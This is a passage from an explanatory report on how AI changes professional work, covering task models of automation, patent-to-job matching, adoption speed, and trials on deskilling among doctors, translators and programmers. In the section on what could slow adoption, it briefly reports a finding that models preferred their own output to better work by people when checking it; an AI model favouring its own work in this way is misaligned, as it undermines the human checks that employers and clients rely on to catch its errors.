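Within the exposed groups, workers between the 70th and 95th percentiles of pay lost the most. Kogan and colleagues had found a similar pattern within occupations but attributed it to skills becoming obsolete. Both explanations could apply to a profession, since a specialist's pay may include both a reward for rare knowledge and a rent from a license. Acemoglu and Restrepo's evidence comes mostly from workers without college degrees, so applying it to doctors or lawyers is a guess, though a reasonable one. A license gives an employer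 a stronger reason to automate, but it may also make automation illegal.

### Five kinds of technology

Automation is one of five kinds of technology that Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish. Most of their examples come from an electrician's work.

| Kind of technology | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting (makes workers faster at what they do) | Electric cable stripper in place of a hand tool | Could rise or fall | Little change |
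| Capital-augmenting (improves an existing machine) | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Could rise or fall | Little change |
| Automation | Robot that installs cable | Falls | Falls |
| New-task | Fiber-optic networks | Rises | Rises |
| Expertise-leveling (lets less expert workers do others' tasks) | Blood oximeter | Rises for newcomers, may fall for others | Could rise or fall |

The oximeter, which measures the oxygen in a patient's blood, lets a medical technician get a result that once required one person to draw blood, another to analyze it and a doctor or nurse to interpret it. The technician becomes more valuable, and the others may become less valuable unless they have harder work to move on to. Ride-hailing apps likewise made it unnecessary for taxi drivers to know the streets. The number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose by about 60 percent between 2000 and 2018, while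 their earnings fell relative to the average worker's.

Workers often see these differences. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them time, but their demands in the 2023 strike included limits on AI. They are paid for knowing how to construct a story, and a program that writes stories competes with that knowledge.

The same program can belong to more than one category. An AI assistant at Schneider Electric, an electrical equipment company, helps engineers and electricians diagnose faults and has reportedly halved the time engineers spend on maintenance reports. Acemoglu and colleagues expect it to raise demand for these workers by letting them take on harder repairs. But they note it could also help less experienced technicians compete with experienced ones, and they have no data on its effect on wages.

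They call only one of the five kinds of technology, the kind that creates new tasks, unambiguously good for workers. But their example of Amazon shows that the new tasks must also require scarce expertise for workers to benefit. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery. Much of this work was new in some sense, but people could learn it quickly, and it paid poorly.

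### Who gets the new work

MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* summarizes a study by Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller, which used the job titles people wrote on census forms and surveys to find out who does new work and what it pays. Between 2011 and 2023, 18 percent of American workers held jobs that had first appeared since 1970. They earned more than similar workers in older occupations, and the pay gap was four times as large for new work that came from technology as for other new work, such as conference planning.

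The extra pay was highest in the newest jobs and shrank as more people learned the skills. A profession that loses old tasks would therefore need a steady supply of new ones to keep its pay up.

Workers under 30 were the most likely to hold the new jobs, and those aged 55 to 64 were the least likely. People with advanced degrees were 2.9 percentage points more likely to hold them than high school graduates. A displaced 55-year-old lawyer's education would thus make her more likely to hold one of these jobs, but her age would make her less likely to.

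Governments can influence how much new work appears. In counties where the United States built large war plants in the 1940s, the share of people in new work in 1950 was 0.35 percentage points higher than in similar counties. The two groups had not differed in 1940, which suggests the plants were the cause. However, the effect was small and came from enormous military orders, so it offers little guidance on what a modest subsidy could achieve today.

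### Where the models could fail

The expertise model depends on four assumptions that may not hold for professional work.

The model ranks all workers on a single scale of skill. This works for air traffic controllers and crossing guards, but a translator and a data scientist are both experts, and neither can do the other's job. There is some evidence for a rough hierarchy, since an earlier study by Acemoglu and Restrepo found that people displaced from routine work mainly pushed down the pay of less educated workers. But if professional skills can't be ranked this way, a displaced translator may be unable to find other expert work, and the people who enter a simplified job may have different skills from those who leave, not just less skill.

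Autor and Thompson also assume that employers cannot split up a job's tasks. Demirer and colleagues let employers change which tasks make up a job, and find a reason why AI might take over several neighboring steps at once. A person who uses AI for three separate steps has to check its work three times, but if AI does all three in a row, she checks only the last result.

Suppose each check takes an hour and the work must be repeated whenever AI gets a step wrong. If AI gets each step right 90 percent of the time, checking three steps separately takes an average of 3.3 hours. If AI does the three steps as a chain, it succeeds 73 percent of the time, and checking only the final result takes an average of about 1.4 hours. At 50 percent reliability, the chain takes longer, 8 hours compared with 6. A modest improvement in AI can therefore make it worthwhile to hand over a whole block of work,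 including a step a person would do better. For the data scientist, AI might take over finding the data, building the analysis and drafting the report, even if she is still better at the analysis.

Demirer and colleagues find signs of this in data on how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. AI tended to do consecutive steps, and it was more likely to do a given step in workflows where it also did the neighboring ones. A language model had to work out the order of the steps for many occupations, but the pattern also appeared in business processes that practitioners had ordered themselves. Over time, employers may redraw jobs around these blocks of steps. Demirer and colleagues do not predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower, because AI makes it cheaper both to give one person many tasks and to divide them among several people.

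The third assumption is elastic demand, meaning that when a service becomes cheaper, customers buy so much more of it that they spend more in total. Newspaper publishers responded to cheap typesetting by adding pages, but builders did not buy enough planed stone to save the stonecutters' jobs. If accountants become twice as productive and clients buy only 50 percent more of their work, a quarter of the accountants are no longer needed, however difficult their remaining tasks are. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that limited demand could also explain why there are fewer accounting clerks. Consistent with this, the clerks' combined hourly pay fell by about 5 percent between 1980 and 2018, although each of them earned more.

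The model assumes that some tasks always remain for people. When no tasks remain, an occupation can lose both pay and jobs, or disappear. Mechanical switching took over nearly all of telephone operators' work, which is why theirs was one of the four occupations that did not fit the employment predictions.

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which any task could eventually be automated. Work produces data, and the data train machines to do more of the work. The outcome depends on how easily one task can substitute for another and on how much machines doing one task can learn from data about others. If machines keep improving only at the tasks they already do well, some work stays with people, and wages can grow without limit. If the data eventually improve machines at every task, wages rise at first and then level off, because workers' loss of tasks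 cancels out the gains from higher productivity.

Even then, people's share of tasks shrinks slowly in the long run. People keep some tasks that machines could do because computing power is limited and more valuable elsewhere. If the economy can keep building machines, output in the model grows explosively, but wages stagnate.

The wage identity shows how wages could level off instead of collapsing. If the labor share fell from 0.60 to 0.05, the average wage would stay the same as long as output per worker rose twelvefold. Workers would then receive a twentieth of all income, and the owners of machines and other capital would receive the rest. Autor and Thompson also consider a harsher case, in which machines do everything so cheaply that human labor is worth nothing. Which case occurs depends largely on whether computing power stays scarce enough that employers still have a reason to hire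 people. Farboodi and colleagues include only one kind of worker in their model, so they make no prediction about whether lawyers or cleaners would lose their tasks first.

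## What can AI replace that earlier machines could not?

Task models predict how a job changes once machines take over some of its tasks, but economists still have to work out which tasks a machine can do. AI learns from examples, so it can take on work that skilled people do well but cannot fully explain.

### Polanyi's paradox

In 1966 Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote that "we know more than we can tell". A child learns to ride a bicycle by trial and error, without studying the physics of balance. Most people can recognize a friend in a baby photograph, but few could list the rules for doing it. Economists use the term Polanyi's paradox for this ability to do things we can't fully explain.

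The paradox limited what software could do, because a programmer had to specify every step, branch and exception in advance. The programmers of LEO, the 1950s payroll computer, could do this because pay followed rules. Nobody could specify the steps for deciding which of a patient's complaints matters most, or for making an argument persuasive. Rule-based software could therefore take over professionals' routine paperwork but not their judgment.

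Before AI, engineers could sometimes mechanize work that required a skill they could not describe by changing the process so that nobody needed the skill. The Owens machine, for example, used suction instead of imitating a glassblower. General Electric's record-playback system did copy a machinist's movements, but it could only make the same part again. Diagnosis and legal argument are harder to redesign this way because each case differs from the last.

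Autor and Thompson argue that AI has overcome Polanyi's paradox. Suppose programmers write a diagnostic system that weighs ten variables. More data will improve how it weighs those ten, but it will never find that an eleventh also predicts the disease. A machine-learning system can find the eleventh, and others that no doctor has identified. Before AI, work animals were the main tools that could learn from experience in this way.

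Autor and Thompson think this ability, rather than its reach into skilled work, sets AI apart. They reject the idea that earlier machines predictably replaced unskilled work before skilled work. Factories ruined clockmakers, cobblers and wheelwrights who had spent decades mastering their trades, much as machines ruined the calico printers and glassblowers. Long training is therefore a poor guide to whether a machine can do a job. It may matter more whether a system has enough examples to learn from, and lawyers, programmers and analysts produce contracts, code and reports in enormous quantities.

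AI systems usually cannot explain what they have learned either, a problem Autor calls "Polanyi's revenge". A system may give a doctor a correct diagnosis without a reason she can check or share with the patient.

### Matching two centuries of patents to jobs

Whether people lose their jobs to new technology also depends on how its effects are spread across their tasks. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Technology and Labor Markets* by comparing American patents with the work people did from 1850 on.

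The US government's first detailed dictionary of occupations dates from 1939, so the researchers had a language model search the web and list the tasks of each census occupation in each decade, about fourteen per occupation. A language model also summarized the main invention in each patent. The researchers converted the tasks and summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measured how similar each task was to each summary. They counted a task as exposed to a patent if the match was among the closest 5 percent for the period.

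The method matched telephone operators with patents for automatic telephone exchanges, and it matched accountants and financial officers with a later patent for managing financial accounts. Some matched inventions may have helped workers instead of replacing them, such as an early calculating machine that the method matched with the accountant's task of preparing financial statements.

Liu and colleagues then calculated two figures for each occupation. Average exposure is the mean across its tasks, and concentration, the average squared distance from that mean, measures how unevenly the exposure is spread. For example, one job might have ten tasks with an exposure of 0.2 each, while another has two tasks with an exposure of 1 and eight with none. Average exposure is 0.2 in both jobs, but concentration is 0 in the first and 0.16 in the second. Workers in the first job compete with machines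 in every task, whereas workers in the second can put their time into the eight unexposed tasks and get more done overall, which makes them more valuable to an employer.

The estimates fit this reasoning. The table shows how employment growth changed, in percentage points, when each measure rose by one standard deviation.

| Measure | Over ten years | Over twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| Average exposure | −11 to −13 | −21 to −24 |
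| Concentration, at the same average exposure | +6 to +7 | +8 to +13 |
| Growth in patents useful to the whole industry (from 1910) | +8 to +11 | +17 to +20 |

Concentration offsets only part of the loss, so an occupation one standard deviation above average on both measures would still grow several points more slowly over ten years than an average one. These effects are relative to other occupations, so they cannot show whether technology raised or lowered total employment. They are also modest compared with the usual variation between occupations, whose ten-year growth had a standard deviation of about 75 percent.

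Inventors might have aimed their machines at occupations that were already short of workers. To allow for this, Liu and colleagues used breakthroughs in one field to predict later inventions in another, such as advances in information storage that led to new computing patents. The results barely changed, but they were weak for 1880 to 1920, when census job categories were inconsistent.

The economist Christina Patterson raised a harder problem in a published comment. She asked a language model to list a 1920s telephone operator's tasks, and it listed twelve, including plugging in cords and watching lights. Most were parts of a single task, connecting calls, which the model estimated made up roughly 80 percent of the job. Automatic switching would therefore look like broad exposure even though it eliminated one core task. Jobs with concentrated exposure may have survived because machines spared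 their core task, rather than because workers moved to other tasks.

The researchers replied that a long list gives an important task extra weight because the task is split into several entries, and that their earlier work, which used official importance ratings, gave similar results. This only partly answers the objection. If Patterson is right, a lawyer should worry more about whether AI can do the task her clients pay for than about how many of her tasks it can do.

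### Cognitive work after 1960

Invention shifted toward cognitive work, as Kogan and colleagues also found, and the shift was gradual. According to NBER's *Technological Advance and Labor Demand* (2026), manual tasks' share of exposure fell from about 88 percent in 1850 to 60 percent in 2010, while cognitive tasks' share rose from about 8 percent to 36 percent.

Throughout the period after 1910, occupations whose manual tasks were more exposed grew more slowly. For cognitive tasks, the effect of exposure also changed. Occupations whose cognitive tasks were more exposed grew faster between 1910 and 1970, probably because machines such as calculators made office workers more useful, but they grew more slowly in the data for 1960 to 2020. The estimated loss over ten years was about half as large as for manual tasks, and less certain. Exposure of interpersonal tasks, such as advising or caring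 for people, had no clear effect in either period.

Between 1910 and 2020, employment nevertheless grew 3.1 percentage points a year faster in the most educated fifth of occupations than in the least educated fifth. Technology accounted for about 1.1 points of that gap. It still contributed 0.9 points after 1980, because machines continued to displace more manual than cognitive work.

Bryan Seegmiller, who co-wrote the study, therefore sees AI as continuing a change that computers began. In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Turning Back the Clock on the Job Market?* (2026), he calls it "a 50-year trend in the making". But he thinks AI differs because earlier technologies affected a mix of manual and cognitive work, while AI is aimed mainly at white-collar jobs.

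### A forecast that reverses the old trend

Liu and colleagues used their model to forecast the next ten years. They assumed AI could do any cognitive task that takes a person less than a year to learn. They treated tasks that take one to five years to learn as half exposed, and those that take more than five years as safe. This left about a third of all tasks exposed. They also assumed the price of AI would fall by 14 percent a year, as computer prices did between 1984 and 2015.

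The table gives the predicted change in demand for labor, in percent per year. "Middle-skill" jobs here are those in production, transportation and construction. The last column replaces the training-time rule with Tyna Eloundou and colleagues' ratings of which tasks language models can help with.

| Comparison | Training-time rule | Task ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Most educated occupations against least educated | −0.65 | −1.21 |
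| Managers against middle-skill jobs | −0.59 | −1.05 |
| Sales staff and professionals against middle-skill jobs | −0.29 | −0.82 |
| Clerks and technicians against middle-skill jobs | −0.85 | −1.12 |
| Occupations with most women against those with fewest | −0.53 | −0.56 |

This would slowly reverse a century-long trend. After ten years, demand for sales staff and professionals relative to middle-skill jobs would be about 3 percent lower under the first rule and about 8 percent lower under the second. The forecast leaves out any new tasks that AI creates. It also covers only income from work, so total inequality could still rise if a few people own most of the AI.

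Professionals do fairly well in the first column partly because Liu and colleagues assumed that the tasks requiring the longest training are safe. Other measures find the greatest exposure nearer the top of the pay scale. William Kerr, who also commented on the study, reproduced a comparison of patents and tasks that Michael Webb made around 2020. In it, industrial robots were most relevant to jobs in the bottom half of the wage distribution, software to jobs in the middle, and AI to jobs near the 90th percentile. Monroe (2025), in *Workplace exposure to artificial intelligence is higher among U.S. workers*, also links higher exposure to higher wages, although the result depends on how people use AI.

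### Does long training protect a task?

The training-time rule assumes that the tasks that take people longest to learn are also the hardest for AI. Programming is strong evidence against it. Good programmers usually need years of practice, yet Anthropic's model Claude now writes about 90 percent of the company's code, according to Ducellier's report on Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public (*90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, 2026). The rule looks too cautious in treating such tasks as only half exposed.

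However, programmers do more than write code. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work, which still requires expertise. Other employers are probably well behind Anthropic in using Claude, because Anthropic sells the model, knows it better than anyone else and has a strong incentive to use it.

AI does less well on tests of ordinary professional work. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave models tasks from its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In an earlier trial, AI had failed every task that one of the group's researchers gave it. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that by October 2026 the best models averaged 65 percent on the group's grading scheme. They think standard benchmarks overstate what AI can do at work, because test designers favor tasks that are easy to grade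 and developers sometimes train models for the test.

A November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models, including newer ones, and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2, the stronger of the two leading models, averaged 82 percent. In research, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. But two Claude models reached the level of a paid contractor at analyzing a data center.

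Epoch's tasks come from one small organization, and a customer may accept work that falls short of an employee's standard if it costs far less. Still, the two kinds of evidence point to errors in both directions, since AI does some work that takes people years to learn but struggles with choices that a good junior researcher makes every day. Only about 5 percent of tasks require more than five years' training, so adding them would change the forecast little. The forecast depends much more on the 32 percent that require one to five years.

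The assumed price decline of 14 percent a year also looks cautious. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that customers' cost per task fell 40 percent from one Claude model to a later one. At the assumed rate, that fall would take more than three years. This is one company's figure for two of its own products, so it may not hold for AI in general.

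### How fast is it spreading?

Power looms were rare in Britain in 1813 and common twenty years later. Manufacturers had to build each loom and house it in a factory, whereas an office can usually use a new AI model through computers it already owns. Developers have to build data centers, but an improved model can reach millions of users on the day of its release. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the first widely used chatbot of its kind, in November 2022. Less than four years later, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code.

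The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming used an American survey from August 2024 to compare the spread of generative AI with that of earlier technologies. Measured from each technology's first mass-market product, generative AI had spread at work about as quickly as the personal computer. When use at home was included, it had spread faster than either the personal computer or the internet.

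Using a tool is easier than reorganizing work around it. In a discussion of the patent study, the economist John Haltiwanger noted that inventors patented the barcode in 1952, but it took decades to transform shops. Liu and colleagues found that an invention's effect on employment kept growing for about fifty years. Office computers arrived decades before the large fall in the share of American jobs in offices and factories.

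Current use of AI is also very uneven. Rijo reports that employers pay less than $75 a month on average for each business user of Claude who does not write code. That is under $900 a year, less than 1 percent of a typical American data scientist's pay. Such low spending suggests that most of these users use AI lightly, although it could also mean that the help is cheap. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026) that the most capable models are already not worth their price for many tasks.

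Meanwhile, AI is getting faster. OpenAI tested how well its models use a computer for tasks such as filling in forms or updating customer records. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 percent and 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Employers who waited because AI was slow or unreliable may see those reasons disappear before they have finished reorganizing. A profession could therefore change slowly for several years and then quickly, as happened with the telephone operators in each city.

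### Would displaced professionals have somewhere to go?

An automatic telephone exchange could replace operators but could not type letters or serve customers, so young women took jobs as secretaries and waitresses instead. A single AI model can do parts of many jobs. Kan and colleagues test models on 206 tasks in eleven fields, including law, finance, biology, chip design and software engineering. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest overall, though it did poorly at software engineering.

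A lawyer who lost her job might once have moved into compliance, consulting or policy analysis. All three consist largely of reading, writing and judgment, so the same model that displaced her could reduce demand there too. This overlap means AI can affect more occupations at once than the machines that each displaced a single craft, even if it takes over only part of each job.

In the forecast, relative demand moves toward production, transportation and construction. These jobs would make little use of a lawyer's training, and most would pay her less. Her age would also count against her. Liu and colleagues followed age groups over a decade, without separating out concentration. They found that a fairly large rise in exposure reduced the number of workers in an occupation by about 11 percent among those aged 46 to 65 at the start of the decade, and by about 7 percent among those aged 26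 to 45. The loss among those under 26 was too small to distinguish from zero.

Exposure to AI does not eliminate a job entirely, and professions differ in how much they mix desk work with other tasks. A doctor examines patients, reassures them and performs procedures, so her exposure is concentrated in part of her work. A translator or a financial analyst may spend nearly the whole day on tasks that AI can attempt. If the historical pattern holds, translation should shrink more than medicine. Nursing and teaching are also hard to automate, and for that reason the economist Michèle Tertilt doubted the forecast decline in women's jobs. Dimitris Papanikolaou, who co-wrote the study, replied that the decline comes mainly from clerical and administrative work.

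Manual jobs may not stay safe either. Kerr notes that companies are investing heavily in combining AI with robots, and says "all bets are off" about which occupations would then be most threatened. To show how far this could go, he cites Kernel, a restaurant that opened in New York in 2024 and used a robot arm and ordering apps to run with three workers instead of the usual ten or more. The business failed, so for now it mainly shows what companies hope robots can do.

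### What could slow it down

Licensing laws can keep a capable system out of use, and so can liability, because somebody has to answer for mistakes. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers were responsible for the brief regardless of who or what wrote it. When errors are costly, a qualified person must check the work, which takes back some of the time AI saves. AI cannot yet be trusted to do all the checking. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

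Customers may also want a person present. Kerr expects most parents to insist on an adult aboard a self-driving school bus to look after the children. But one person can sometimes cover more work than before. He describes a Brazilian company, IONIC Health, whose equipment lets a technician operate medical scanners at several sites at once. Patients still deal with staff at each site, but the hospitals need fewer operators.

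Automating a task can be worth more when it is the last one that still needs people. Kerr visited a warehouse where robots collected goods from deep shelves across several floors, a layout that people could not easily have used. As long as even one step needs workers, the owner has to design the building for them. Similarly, a law firm that needed lawyers only to approve AI's drafts would have a strong reason to seek a change in the rules requiring their approval, or to give each lawyer many more drafts to approve.

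Human checking of AI's work may also stop being useful. In chess, teams of people and computers briefly played better than either could alone, until the computers improved so much that the people no longer helped. Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults in 2030 will have jobs much like today's, but they are less sure about 2040 and 2050.

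## Is AI lowering or raising the skill that professional work needs?

AI is lowering the skill needed to produce many standard pieces of professional work, such as a short report or a simple program. The skill needed to tell whether the work is right has fallen much less, and in some jobs it is becoming the main thing employers pay for. Braverman and his critics argued about this kind of change, in the skill that jobs require. Whether people who rely on AI lose their own skills, or never acquire them, is a separate question, because someone can get worse at a job that stays just as hard.

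### Who gains most from AI's help

In early trials, beginners usually gained most. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer support agents as a software company introduced a tool that suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. The tool was built on GPT-3, an early language model. On average, agents resolved 15 percent more problems an hour with it. Less skilled agents resolved 30 percent more, while the best agents hardly sped up and the quality of their conversations fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience did as well with the tool as agents with more than six months' experience did without it. A newcomer therefore needed less skill to reach a given standard, but the study had no data on wages or on whom the company hired afterward.

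Trials with better-paid workers had similar results. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Below-median consultants improved by 43 percent and above-median ones by 17 percent, according to Catrinescu's *The Capability Transfer* (2026). In field experiments with 4,867 software developers at three large companies, an AI coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26 percent. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that the gain was concentrated among junior developers, and that senior developers who knew their company's code gained little or nothing.

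These tools are now several generations old, but the pattern still appears in a recent randomized experiment. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), AI raised productivity most among less educated participants, largely by helping them work out an answer and write it up.

AI sometimes widens the gap, however. When small business owners in Kenya received advice from GPT-4, the stronger businesses did better and the weaker ones did worse. Dell'Acqua's consultants also had one task beyond the model's ability, and those with AI were less likely to get it right than those without. *Verified, not generated* (2026) offers an explanation for both kinds of result. AI narrows gaps when its output is reliably good or already contains the expertise that weaker workers lack, as when support agents could safely send most of the suggested replies. It can widen them when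 users have to decide which advice to accept, as the Kenyan owners did when some of the business ideas were bad.

The ability to make such decisions differs somewhat from ordinary expertise. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with or without a language model. Skill at questioning the model and checking its answers predicted who gained from AI, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People who lacked that skill gained little or did worse.

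The evidence on experts is mixed and goes out of date quickly. In a trial described by *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026), 16 experienced programmers worked on their own open-source projects. They expected AI to make them 20 to 24 percent faster, but with the tools of early 2025 they took 19 percent longer. AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, have since become much more capable, but *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) reports that during two test days at a company, an agent did not help developers finish more tasks or finish them faster, except for some highly repetitive code. The developers were still learning to use the agent, so their results may have been different after a year of practice.

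Some evidence suggests that agents suit experienced people better than earlier tools did. Catrinescu cites a 2026 study by Sarkar in which experienced developers accepted more of an agent's suggestions than beginners did. The pattern was the opposite with autocompletion, an older kind of tool that finishes code as the programmer types. This difference is plausible because using an agent requires giving clear instructions and judging the finished product. But acceptance rates don't measure how much people get done, and few good trials have compared how much experts and beginners gain from current agents.

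### Translators who correct machines

Translators moved from producing work to checking it before most other professionals did. As machine translation improved, clients increasingly sent them a machine's draft to correct, a job called post-editing. *From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026) describes how post-editing went from a marginal part of the language industry to a central one. Clients pay less for it than for translation from scratch, because the machine has supposedly done most of the work.

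Suppose a translator earns 10 cents a word and translates 400 words an hour, or $40 an hour. If correcting a machine translation pays 6 cents a word, she must correct about 670 words an hour to earn the same. She can do that if the draft needs few changes, but if careful checking limits her to 500 words an hour, she earns $30.

Checking a machine translation can also be harder than translating from scratch. Early machine translation was often clumsy, which made errors easy to spot. A modern draft can read perfectly and still have "may" where the original says a tenant "must" leave. The translator has to compare the draft with the original without letting the draft's wording bias how she reads the original. When she translates from scratch, she still has to work out the meaning, but without a plausible wrong answer in front of her.

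In Autor and Thompson's model, a job that loses its easy tasks and keeps its hard ones should pay more, but post-editing machine translations pays less. Rajpal argues that this is because clients see correction as work almost anyone can do. He cites experiments by Jin Kim and colleagues in which people paid less for AI-assisted work of the same quality because they thought the worker had put in less effort and contributed less to the result. A client who cannot read the translation would also struggle to notice the error a good translator prevented. And if each translator can handle more text, competition for the remaining work may push down rates even when clients value translators' skill.

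Rajpal's position paper relies partly on an unfinished set of interviews with freelancers and gives no figure for the discount. It supports the claim that translators' work changed and its price fell, but it cannot show how much of the fall came from undervalued skill and how much from time saved.

### Programmers make the same move

Programming is now changing in a similar way. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) observed 13 experienced developers at work and surveyed 99. The developers planned the work themselves, gave agents only a few tasks at a time and supervised them closely. They did not trust agents with complex tasks or the core logic of a program. Agents have improved since, and engineers at Anthropic increasingly direct and review Claude's work.

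Programmers have two advantages over translators. They can run a program and test it automatically, whereas no test can confirm that a translated sentence means the same as the original. Most programmers also earn salaries, so an hour spent looking for an error does not immediately cut their pay. Freelance programmers are more like translators. Rajpal writes that clients pay them less to repair AI-written code, although finding a plausible-looking bug can take more experience than writing the code. Automatic tests catch only the problems somebody thought to test for, and generated code can pass them and still be insecure.

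Human review is a weaker safeguard if AI makes people too ready to answer. Catrinescu describes five experiments in which Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro asked 3,132 participants questions on which the AI's advice was almost always wrong. In one experiment, 35 percent of answers without AI were some form of "I don't know", compared with 1 percent when the advice appeared automatically. Professionals checking a system that is usually right might behave differently, but they would also get less practice at spotting its mistakes.

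Rajpal expects that, as AI improves, it will also take over much of the work of checking and correcting drafts. Workers who have spent years on those repairs would then have neither their old skills nor new ones.

### Do experienced professionals lose their skills?

The best-known evidence that using AI can erode professionals' skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, at four Polish centers. The centers began using AI to highlight possible growths in late 2021, with the AI on for some days and off for others. The paper compares 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced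 with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

This would be a worrying loss if AI caused it, but other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening program in January 2022, so the centers took more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients also differed somewhat after the change, though Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. The average number of adenomas per examination fell too, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the number of advanced adenomas did not change.

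The study's result is harder to interpret because doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, still fewer than they had found before AI was introduced. If loss of skill explained the whole decline, AI made up for only about half of it. A change in patients or working conditions could have lowered the detection rates both with and without AI.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimeters or more.

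| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no clear gain or loss once the AI was removed. The trial could have missed a modest effect, because three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Those doctors also gained months of ordinary practice during the trial, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

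The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may fade after AI is removed. If so, the Polish doctors may still have known how to find adenomas but become less attentive on days without AI. That would still matter to patients, since most hospitals that buy AI will keep using it, and it will sometimes be unavailable or wrong.

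*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no direct evidence of lost skill other than the Polish study. Aviation offers a longer record. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, report that automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to keep track of a situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. They also cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' skills. But students using a calculator still have to decide what to calculate, which AI can do for them.

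### Learning with AI

The evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill is stronger, because researchers have tested it in randomized trials. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library they had not used before. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. On a quiz afterward, taken without AI, the AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The AI group was not clearly faster at the tasks. According to Anthropic, which supported the research, the gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill a programmer most needs to check AI's work.

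The result depended on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups. Average scores ranged from 65 to 86 percent in the three groups that asked for explanations or worked through the ideas themselves, and from 24 to 39 percent in the three that left most of the thinking to AI. Participants chose their own approach, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions. The quiz also came right after one short session and tested knowledge of a new tool rather than the general programming ability most participants had built up over years.

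Students using AI can also produce better work but remember less of it. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), a trial with 55 students, the AI group scored 89 percent on a coding assessment, compared with 69 percent for those who worked without AI. Right afterward, 48 percent of the AI group could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 85 percent of the other group.

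AI can also teach. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews trials that measured what people could do after researchers took the AI away. Trials by Bastani, Barcaui, Contractor and Reyes, and Kumar and their colleagues illustrate the range of results.

| Trial | Participants | Help from AI | Later performance without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani | About 1,000 high school math students | Chatbot that gave answers | 17% lower |
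| Bastani, second version | Same trial | Chatbot that gave hints | No clear difference |
| Barcaui | 120 | Unrestricted chatbot | 11 percentage points lower after 45 days |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 | AI assistant | 0.27 standard deviations higher |
| Kumar | 968 | Coach that assessed people's own attempts at empathic communication | 0.98 standard deviations higher |

The math trial is especially informative because both chatbots used the same model. Students did 48 percent better on practice problems with the chatbot that gave answers and 127 percent better with the one that gave hints, but only the students given answers did worse on the exam. An employer could therefore change what juniors learn by changing how the software responds, without giving up AI.

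Few of these trials followed professionals, and none followed anyone through a career. The closest to long-term evidence is *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which tracked 10,419 users of a competitive programming website from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice habits suggested reliance on AI generally improved more slowly, but this pattern did not hold among those linked to elite contest teams. The strongest programmers may know how to learn from AI, or they may have improved quickly for other reasons.

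### Where would senior experts come from?

Juniors in many professions learn by doing the simpler work. A new lawyer reviews documents, and a new programmer fixes small bugs. This work pays for some of their training, because clients or employers need it done anyway. If a firm saves money by giving this work to AI, it may have nobody ready to replace its senior staff in ten years.

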